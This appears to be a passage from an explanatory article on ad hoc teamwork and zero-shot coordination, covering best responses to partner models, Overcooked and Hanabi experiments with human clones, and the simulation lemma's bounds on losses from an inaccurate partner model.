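# Modelling unfamiliar agents and learning best responses to them

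## What is the problem when an agent joins a group it has not trained with?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. The problem arises when machines built by different people at different times have to work together. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) gave the examples of rescue robots from several developers that meet at an earthquake site, and a new e-commerce program that must work with older ones nobody can change any more. One way to prepare such an agent is to model how the others behave and then train the agent to do as well as it can alongside that model.

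A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or after each history of observations and actions. The agent receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the task is going, and aims for the highest expected total. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a good policy by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those that led to more reward. When other agents share the environment, the rewards also depend on their actions, so how good a policy is depends on what the others do. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected total reward given the other agents' policies. In practice, training finds an approximate best response.

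Developers often have no partners to train an agent with, so they use self-play, which means training or testing the agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together. A very small game is enough to show how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ.

### The matching game

Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Both receive a reward of 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. In self-play, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, both soon settle on the same option, either always A or always B. Once the copy plays A slightly more often than B, A earns the learner a slightly higher average reward, so the learner plays A more often too. Each outcome is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone follows it.

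Suppose two laboratories each train a pair of agents that scores 1 together, and then swap partners. A swapped pair scores 1 if the two training runs settled on the same option, and 0 otherwise. If a run settles on A with probability q, the average cross-play score is q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.82 when q = 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when q = 0.5. No actual pair scores 0.5, since half of the pairs always succeed and the other half always fail. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must swerve left or right to avoid each other. Robots trained separately by self-play crash half the time when they meet, even though their self-play scores were perfect.

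If an agent expects a stranger to play A with probability p, choosing A earns p on average and choosing B earns 1 − p. The best response is therefore always to play A when p is above one half and always to play B when p is below it. At exactly one half, every policy earns 0.5. An agent that puts p at 0.51 should act just like one that puts it at 0.99, although it can expect only about half the reward. A rough estimate of p does no harm as long as it falls on the same side of one half as the true value. But an agent that believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.1 plays A and earns 0.1 on average, when B would have earned 0.9. The rules of the game don't determine p, so the agent needs evidence about its partner, such as from recorded play or from watching the partner act.

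### Folding a fixed partner into the environment

Once the agent has an estimate of the partner's policy, finding the best response becomes a familiar problem. Single-agent reinforcement learning usually works on a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for the reward and the next state that depend only on the present state and action. With a partner present, the rules depend on two actions. Write T(s′|s,a,b) for the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent does a and the partner does b, and R(s,a,b) for the agent's reward. If the partner follows a fixed policy π(b|s), one can average over what the partner might do:

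P(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

r(s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) R(s,a,b)

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the partner is one more source of chance, like dice or weather. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, give this construction and then solve it by value iteration. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward from doing a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The method repeats the update

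Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The values converge, and the policy that picks the action with the highest Q in every state is a best response to π. With several partners, b stands for the list of all their actions. The reward need not be a shared one, either. R can be the agent's own, and the same averaging then yields a best response to a rival.

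Suppose an agent and its partner are making a soup that needs one more onion. They can serve the soup, which is worth 20 points, only if one of them fetches the onion and the other fetches a dish. If the partner fetches the onion with probability 0.8 and the dish otherwise, the agent's expected reward is 16 points for fetching the dish and 4 for fetching the onion. The agent can work this out without knowing why the partner tends to fetch the onion.

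In a large game, the developer runs a standard single-agent learning algorithm in a simulator instead of computing these sums. The partner's moves in the simulator are chosen by a partner model, which is the agent's representation of the other's policy. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, where the partner model was a network that imitated recorded human play.

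This construction requires π to stay the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen, but not when everyone is learning at once. If the partner revises its policy, P changes too, and the agent's past experience no longer describes its current environment.

A fixed policy can still react to what the agent does. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built neural networks that stand in for human players. Their weights never change during a test, but their choices depend on the history of the game, including the other player's moves. Such a partner can also be treated as part of the environment, provided that s contains the history to which the partner reacts. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured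 Multiagent Environments* (2019) allows the other agents to follow any rule that turns histories into action probabilities, even a learning algorithm. In principle, then, a partner that learns by a known rule can be treated the same way, but in practice the rule is seldom known and the histories are long.

History also matters because it can reveal which policy the partner is following. In a ten-round matching game, one partner might toss a fair coin every round, while another always chooses the same option, equally likely to be A or B. The forecast for the first round is 0.5 in both cases. The agent can expect 5 points against the coin-tosser. Against the committed partner, it can guess once and then match the choice it saw for the remaining nine rounds, for an expected 9.5 points. An agent without memory would treat the two partners alike and expect 4.5 fewer points against the committed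 one. Bighashdel and colleagues note that a mixture of possible partner policies formally creates a problem with a hidden variable, the policy the partner is following, and that an agent that remembers everything can replace the mixture with a single policy that depends on the history.

In many tasks, the agent also cannot see the whole state. Fixing the partner's policy then leaves a partially observable Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which the agent must weigh the probabilities of things it cannot see. These include what the partner has seen, because the partner's next action depends on it. According to *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021), the agent has to track the current state together with the others' observation histories, whose number grows exponentially with time. A partner who receives one of two signals at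 every step has more than a million possible histories after twenty steps. The paper makes the calculation manageable by giving the others policies with a small set of internal memory states, which the agent tracks instead of the full histories. However, a real stranger's memory may not fit such a description.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Research on joining an unknown team is older than the deep-learning methods that now dominate it. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) proposed two techniques for robot soccer, one adaptive and one predictive, for a single player that joins an existing team it knows nothing about. Five years later, Stone and colleagues posed the problem as a general challenge with a test procedure. The tester draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, checks that the team can do the task, and replaces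 a random member with the candidate agent. After many tasks and teams, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player for that pool, though a different pool might reverse the result. Candidates may know who is in the pool, but not whom they will meet next. For a teammate with a fixed strategy, Stone and colleagues proposed that the agent learn the strategy and play the best response to it. They warned that even this simple setting becomes intricate once the teammate adapts.

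*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions that have since become standard. The agent has not trained or made agreements with its teammates beforehand. It cannot rewrite their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. They all share an objective, and any individual aims they have do not conflict with it.

In zero-shot coordination, designers look for a training method whose separately trained agents cooperate the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had in mind firms that build self-driving cars independently and can agree on a learning rule, but not on the policies it produces. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers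 and 0.9 for the tenth. Nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so players who aim for them match with probability 1/9 and get an average reward of about 0.11. The tenth lever is unique, so two players who both reason this way will choose it and get 0.9.

An agent built for ad hoc teamwork may play the same game differently. Self-play agents never settle on the 0.9 lever, because a pair trained together can always do better. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a best response to a population of such agents is therefore to pick at random among the other nine levers. This earns only 0.11 on average, but the 0.9 lever would earn nothing. Each choice is right under its own assumptions about partners. An ad hoc teamwork agent must work with partners as they are, whereas in zero-shot coordination the partners are assumed to have been prepared for strangers too. Researchers define the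 boundary between the two problems differently. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards, while Dizdarević and colleagues separate the two by whether the partners come from the same training algorithm.

### Why a weak opponent is easier to handle than a weak partner

Self-play produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker without any model of human play, but the same method can fail with a teammate. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that different equilibria are interchangeable in these games. An agent that has found its half of any equilibrium therefore has a guaranteed minimum reward against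 every opponent. If the opponent plays badly, the agent's reward stays the same or goes up.

Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to contrast competition with cooperation. In both, the program chooses its move on the assumption that the human will play perfectly. In the competitive tree, it takes the branch that guarantees it 3, and when the human errs, it gets 7 instead. In the cooperative tree, it takes the branch that can lead to a joint reward of 8, but the human then chooses the wrong branch and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

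A model of the opponent has some value even in zero-sum games, because an agent that knows its opponent's weakness can win more than the guaranteed amount. Without the model, the agent loses only that extra gain and keeps the guarantee. There is no such guarantee in a shared task, or when interests conflict only in part. In the latter case, the players may not even want the same convention.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

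Much of the experimental work uses two games. One is Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move about a small grid kitchen. At each time step, a cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with the tile in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points, and the final score is the total after 400 time steps. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is predicting what the other will do next.

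There are five original layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring, they must travel around a loop without blocking each other. Forced Coordination puts them in separate areas, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

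Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. Bard and colleagues give the full rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team gets a token back when it discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that isn't the next one needed on its stack. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules the score drops to 0 if the team loses all three lives, but some researchers count the points scored until then, so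 scores from different papers are not always comparable.

A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore rely on conventions to read extra meaning into the choice of hint. Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that used one particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". They trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with one another. The gap was smaller for another self-play agent, which they had picked for its cross-play results. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed.

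## How is a best response trained against a model of human play?

Carroll and colleagues published the basic method in 2019, and researchers still use it. They recorded people playing Overcooked together, trained a network to imitate the players, and used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well when paired with that network.

### Cloning recorded games

The players were online workers who played in pairs on a web page, in games of about 1,200 time steps. Carroll and colleagues threw out unfinished games and games in which the pair scored roughly what one person could have scored alone (fewer than 220 points in Cramped Room). This left 17 games for Asymmetric Advantages, 12 for Forced Coordination, and 15 or 16 for each of the other kitchens. The remaining games show reasonably competent pairs, so the models learned little about people who play badly.

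For each layout, the researchers randomly split the games in half and trained a separate model on each half. They used one model, the clone, as a training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for the tests, where it stood in for a person. Each game yielded two records, one for each cook, so each layout had about 36,000 time steps of individual play.

Both models came from behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. The network receives a description of the situation s and outputs a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

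L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i log π_θ(a_i|s_i)

where a_i is the action a person took in situation s_i and N is the number of recorded actions. If the network gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that action adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The reward doesn't appear in the formula. The network learns what people did, whether or not it was a good idea.

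A dozen or so games is very little data for a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as the direction and distance to the nearest onion or to a pot with finished soup. The clones sometimes walked into the other cook over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. Paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

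### From self-play to the clone

The clone then became part of the environment, and the simulator drew the second cook's actions from the clone's probabilities. The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Because serving a soup takes many correct actions in sequence, the researchers also gave small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

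Training with the clone from the start usually went wrong. The clone could already cook, so the agent collected points without doing much and never became good at the game. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with pure self-play and shifted gradually to the clone. If the shift starts at time step t₀ and ends at t₁, the share of self-play at step t in between is

(t₁ − t)/(t₁ − t₀)

In Cramped Room, the agent shifted from self-play to training with the clone between step 500,000 and step 3 million, and trained only with the clone after that. At step 1.75 million, it was splitting its training evenly between the two. Only Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase, because the agent couldn't leave all the work to the clone there.

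Dizdarević and colleagues applied the same schedule to Hanabi and extended it to three players. During the shift, their program randomly selects whether the agent trains in pure self-play, with one clone or with two.

Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, kept Carroll and colleagues' clones but changed the rewards. Their agent earns a bonus of −log π(a|o) for taking action a when it observes o, so an action it chooses with probability 0.1 earns 2.30 and one with probability 0.7 earns 0.36. This encourages the agent to try unusual sequences of actions that might end in a served soup. A second bonus uses the clone to compare the agent's choice with the one it would make after a different human action. The weights on the bonuses change during training so that the agent can explore early and concentrate on the task later. Hao and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method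 achieved about 20% more reward and 38% better sample efficiency than earlier methods.

### Scores with the held-out model

In the simulated tests, Carroll and colleagues paired each kind of agent with the human proxy. They compared the "human-aware" agent, which had trained with the clone, against self-play agents, the clone itself, and agents from population-based training. In population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and the program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest.

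The self-play and population agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with. With the proxy, they struggled to match the clone, which was trained only to imitate and not to maximise reward. The human-aware agent did better than the self-play and population agents, and the clone tended to score in between. In the asymmetric kitchens, the result also depended on which cook the agent controlled. In one of the two roles in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and proxy together beat a team of two self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning has trouble learning the other cook's role in that kitchen.

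The gold standard was the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself, which showed how much better the other agents could have done. Even this agent scored lower with the proxy than two self-play agents do together, because the proxy makes mistakes that no partner can fully make up for. The human-aware agent came closer to the gold standard than the self-play agents did but didn't reach it. It differed from the gold-standard agent only in having trained with the clone instead of the proxy, so the remaining gap measures how much the clone's errors about the proxy lowered its score.

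Those errors were probably small compared with the clone's errors about real people. The clone and the proxy had the same network design and features, and learned from the same kind of players. Carroll and colleagues thought the clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to any real person.

### When a planner trusted the clone

They also tried planning instead of reinforcement learning, but planning was computationally feasible in only two of the kitchens. One planner computed the best joint plan for the two cooks, took its own first step, and replanned after seeing what the other cook did. It outscored reinforcement learning when paired with itself, but its score fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because its plans relied on the other cook moving without delay and human play is slower.

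A second planner received a model of its partner and did well when that model was the proxy itself. When the planner was given the clone instead but still played with the proxy, the team often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers had made every model deterministic, so it always took its most probable action. If the planner waits for a move that the proxy never makes, the kitchen returns to an earlier state and both cooks repeat what they did before, with no randomness to break the cycle. The clone was accurate enough to help an agent that had learned from many varied games with it, but a planner that treated each of the clone's predictions as certain did badly.

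### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, trained by self-play, by population-based training or with the clone (the human-aware agent). The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the remaining two. The type of agent had a statistically significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent outscored the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

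These figures leave out 41 games. The researchers looked through the recordings and removed games in which players hadn't tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. Many players had done this. With these games included, F falls to 4.10, which gives p ≈ .02, although the paper prints p < .01. The lead over the population agent remains significant, but the lead over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06). The evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from simulation, and it depends partly on whether one counts players who don't cooperate.

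Carroll and colleagues guessed that results varied across kitchens because the quality of the clones and of the training varied. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one role of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good and reinforcement learning worked well. In the other role, the agent left most of the work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model of a person, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour from its partner.

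### Routes, pots and giving way

Carroll and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the extra points, based on the recordings. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top pot, though nobody was making any there. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

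In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction around the loop for each part of the task. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave way. The human-aware agent could both lead and follow. When it carried a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

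People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same sequence of moves, even with a person standing in the way, and players learned to stay clear. The proxy can't learn during a game, but players could work around the self-play agent's fixed routine, which may be why the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation. The human-aware agent had never trained with a partner that learns, so it couldn't take advantage of players' ability to adapt.

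### Does the partner have to resemble a person?

A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one takes the agent into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, explains the benefit, but thought it unlikely. They argued that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet those agents failed with the proxy in the same way. They also noted that planners can work out a move from any situation, yet the planner that expected a perfect partner still lost most of its score. The researchers conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the loss, and suggested testing this by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens.

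The reply about populations is weak because the population had only three agents, all with the same network design. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that agents who train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike. The planner is better evidence. Unfamiliar situations never caused it trouble, so its losses must have come from wrong expectations about its partner. But this evidence covers only two kitchens and one kind of wrong expectation.

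Strouse and colleagues also compared the approaches directly. They trained one agent with a human clone, following Carroll and colleagues, and another with 32 self-play agents, each saved at three stages of its training. The clone-trained agent again outscored self-play, but it scored less than the agent with varied partners, even when the test partner was a human proxy, the kind of partner it had trained for. In a study with 114 people, players also scored more with the agent trained without human data, and they preferred it. Without the half-trained partners, that agent's average with the proxy dropped from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen, which they split between the clone and the proxy, so a clone built from more data might have narrowed the gap.

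Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and let them play one another. From those games they saved every tenth state, and then each agent went back to self-play, starting its games from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent ever trained with another, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions. The average scores were:

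| Layout | Self-play, usual starts | Cross-play, usual starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Self-play scores rose there too, to 269 and 184, so cross-play scores were still 71 and 44 points lower. The test partners were all artificial, so these results don't show how much varied starts would help with people. Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. Even in Cramped Room, a person could make these agents, including the human-aware one, get stuck by leaving plates on several counters. Training with the clone had evidently not prepared the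 human-aware agent for everything a person might do.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, came close to running the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained one agent by self-play, without human data, for 3 billion steps on randomly generated kitchens, of which their program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷. People scored higher with this agent than with agents trained on populations of partners, and rated it the best teammate of all the methods tested. An agent that faces a new kitchen every game cannot rely on memorised routes, which seems to make it easier to play with.

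New kitchens don't remove every convention, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this approach in a small foraging game with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal positions, the agent trained as Jha and colleagues had proposed earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. In Overcooked, 73 people played in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They scored highest with the agent that had trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens, although it had never trained in either of these two. No agent in the study had trained with a human clone, so the results don't show whether human data would have helped further.

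Together, these experiments suggest that variety explains much of what the clone contributed in 2019, and that an agent can do well in these kitchens without human data. The cleanest test would compare a clone with an equally random partner that plays unlike a person, but none of the experiments did this. A later experiment with a bad clone showed that a noisy partner isn't always useful.

### A head start for the clone

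Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, wanted clones that work in kitchens where no games have been recorded. Hand-picked features don't carry over easily to arbitrary layouts, so they gave their network the full state of the kitchen, which makes imitation much harder to learn from a few games. A network normally starts with random weights, so its first predictions are close to random behaviour. Yang and colleagues reasoned that human play is closer to perfect than to random, so the network should start from near-perfect play.

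The researchers first trained an agent by self-play across a family of about 10¹³ small kitchens. They copied its weights into the human model, then trained that model further by behaviour cloning on the recorded games. The model could already make soup, so it only had to learn from the recordings how people fall short of perfect play. In a second version, the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that training on the human data could change only how the network turned its internal description of the kitchen into an action.

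The experiment used a simulated human in place of people, with settings partly fitted to real data. The simulated human played 40 games with itself, each in a different kitchen, and half of these games were used for training. The ordinary clone, which started from random weights, completed no deliveries and scored zero in all five test kitchens. The clones with the head start came much closer to the simulated human's score.

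All of these clones had almost the same cross-entropy loss. The simulated human waits in about 55% of time steps, as real players do in this fast game, and the ordinary clone had learned mainly to predict waiting. By a rough calculation, a model that spreads its predictions evenly over six actions has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. A model that always gives waiting a probability of 0.55 and each other action 0.09 has a loss of about 1.41, without using the onions' positions at all. The loss averages over all time steps, but a delivery depends on getting the rare important ones right, so a low loss is poor evidence that a clone will be a useful training partner.

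Yang and colleagues then trained a best response to each clone. In many kitchens, the response to the ordinary clone did worse with the simulated human than plain self-play did, which suggests that training with just any noisy partner is not enough. The responses to the improved clones scored highest in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. They also kept out of the simulated human's way, while the self-play agent often forced it to change course. Yang and colleagues, whose experiments involved no real people, concluded that without a good enough human model, it can be better in Overcooked to assume that people play perfectly. They expected this to hold especially in their kitchens, where people fall short mainly by being slow.

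*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) later used the simulated human from this project, but only for testing. It generated 6,000 kitchens and trained an agent on a selection of them that adjusted as the agent learned. It then paired the agent with the simulated human in five new kitchens, where the agent scored higher than the methods it was compared with.

### People who want something else

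Both the clone and the self-play partner can fail to represent people who play well but have their own preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give the example of a kitchen with onions close by and tomatoes far away. Onion soup is quicker to make, so every agent trained for the game's reward makes it. When a person who prefers tomatoes puts one in the pot, the agent adds onions, and the mixed soup earns no reward.

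They checked the 2019 clones for this kind of blind spot by measuring what share of the cooking and of the deliveries each player did. The recorded people differed widely in how they divided the work, but the clones reproduced only part of that range. A single clone trained on everybody's games doesn't represent each player separately.

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, represents a person's tastes as a second reward that only the simulated person receives. This hidden reward has the form

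R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

where each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is how much the simulated person likes or dislikes it. In the onion-only kitchens, for example, the weight for putting an onion in a pot could be −10, 0 or 10. The method draws the weights at random and trains two agents together. One maximises the hidden reward, and the other maximises the game's real reward. The first becomes a model of a biased person.

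Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward that would lead to it. In the matching game, an agent that maximises its reward plus α times the randomness of its choices, measured as entropy, picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). Hidden rewards of α ln 0.7 for A and α ln 0.3 for B therefore produce a player who chooses A 70% of the time. The theorem covers absurd policies as well as human ones, so it doesn't narrow down which rewards a designer should try. It also doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner. The method's success depends on the list of events, which someone who knows the game has to write.

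In the experiments, the researchers trained 36 biased partners and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They added 18 partners trained for the ordinary reward, then trained the final agent against the combined set of 36. The final agent has a memory, so it can work out during a game what its partner prefers. In Counter Circuit, agents trained without the ordinary partners, or with the near-duplicate biased partners left in, scored lower with the 2019 clones.

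With those clones as test partners, the method had only a small advantage. In one role in Asymmetric Advantages it scored 300, against 283 to 292 for three methods whose training partners all pursued the game's reward. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit it scored about the same as the best of them. The difference was much larger with a scripted partner that always puts tomatoes in the pot. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new agent averaged 278 points with this partner, while the other three averaged 16 to 23. Yu and colleagues had written the script to differ from all the training partners, but a strong preference for tomatoes is the kind of bias their method samples.

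Results with sixty volunteers were more moderate. They first played freely and ranked the agents, then played for the highest score. Scores were similar across agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, people averaged about 158 points with the new agent in one of the roles and 137 with the next best. In a kitchen with three kinds of soup, the averages were 383 with the new agent and at most 324 with the others. Players also preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked one other agent above it. The researchers had slowed all the agents to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials felt they had little to contribute next to a faster partner.

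### Learning the model and the response together

All of these methods first build the partners and then train a response to them. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), a paper on imitating the variety in human behaviour, criticises this division as inefficient, and warns that the human model and the policy trained on it may not fit together. Zhang and colleagues still prepare their partners in advance, but their agent learns to predict and to respond in a single network. The network summarises the game so far in a set of numbers z, which it uses to choose an action and also to predict the next state. Training adds the prediction error

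−log p(s_{t+1}|z, a_t)

to the usual objective, where a_t is the agent's own action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so the network can't predict it well without anticipating the partner.

The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained only with artificial partners. It was more accurate with people who scored well. The researchers could also estimate from z how far an artificial partner had got in its training, and their estimates improved as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, and otherwise turned to another pot to make sure at least one soup got started. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell. Mostly, z captured the partner's general level of skill, and much less what a particular partner was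 about to do.

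## What happens when the model of the partner is wrong?

An agent trained against a partner model does well with the real partner only if the model is accurate in the situations that matter. In some Overcooked kitchens, the clones were inaccurate there. How much the agent can lose depends on how large the model's errors are, how long the task is, and whether the agent's own play leads to situations in which the model is wrong.

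### How small errors add up

Suppose a game lasts H steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that, after every possible history, the model's action probabilities differ from the partner's by at most e in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the partner fetches an onion with probability 0.80 and a dish with probability 0.20, and the model's probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21, the total variation is 0.01.

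Take any fixed policy σ for the agent. Let V(σ) be its expected total reward with the real partner and V̂(σ) its expected total reward with the model. Imagine playing both games side by side with linked dice, so that at each step the partner and the model choose different actions with a probability of at most e. The two games are identical until the first difference. If that comes at step h, the rewards can differ at this step and at all later ones, which makes H − h + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives

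|V(σ) − V̂(σ)| ≤ e[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = eH(H + 1)/2

Now let σ* be the best response to the real partner and σ̂ the best response to the model. The loss from playing σ̂ instead of σ* is

V(σ*) − V(σ̂) = [V(σ*) − V̂(σ*)] + [V̂(σ*) − V̂(σ̂)] + [V̂(σ̂) − V(σ̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy does better against the model than σ̂. The other two are each at most eH(H + 1)/2, so the agent loses at most

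eH(H + 1)

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about training in an inaccurate simulator. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a general proof and the doubling step.

With e = 0.01, an agent can lose at most 1.1 points out of 10 in a ten-step game. At 99 steps the bound reaches 99 points, the whole reward, and for longer games it exceeds the total reward, so it is uninformative. For a 400-step Overcooked game the bound is 1,604 points, although the agent can lose only 400. The bound grows quadratically with the length of the game because a longer game offers more occasions for an error and leaves more reward at stake after each one.

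Lobel and Parr point out that this calculation counts too much. Once the two games have come apart, further disagreements can't separate them again, but the bound adds them anyway. The games still agree after t steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)^t, so the error for a single policy is at most

Σ_{t=1}^{H} [1 − (1 − e)^t]

In the ten-step game, this lowers the possible loss only from 1.1 to 1.07. At 400 steps, the value of a single policy can still be off by 303 points, and doubling that again gives more than 400.

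Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound on a single policy's error holds in every case. Their example is a simulator with a small chance at every step of falling into a state that gives no reward. In a kitchen version of this example, the real partner always stays and the team earns 1 point per step, but the model gives the partner a 1% chance per step of leaving for good, after which the team earns nothing. Over 400 steps, teamwork earns 400 points with the real partner but an average of only about 97 with the model. If the agent can earn 100 points by working alone, that is the best response to the model, and more practice with the model would not change this. The agent therefore gives up 300 points because of a 1% error.

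Many errors are harmless, though, as in the matching game, where the estimate only has to fall on the right side of one half. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a learner only needs to know the environment well enough to compare the plausible policies. Its learner starts from recorded data and can query a simulator about situations it chooses, but a fixed collaborator policy picks the action there. The learner needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries when it asked about situations where the choice between policies was still uncertain than when it spread its queries evenly or by coverage. Some uncertainty could not be resolved, because querying a situation can't show the result of an action the collaborator never takes there.

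### Where the recordings run out

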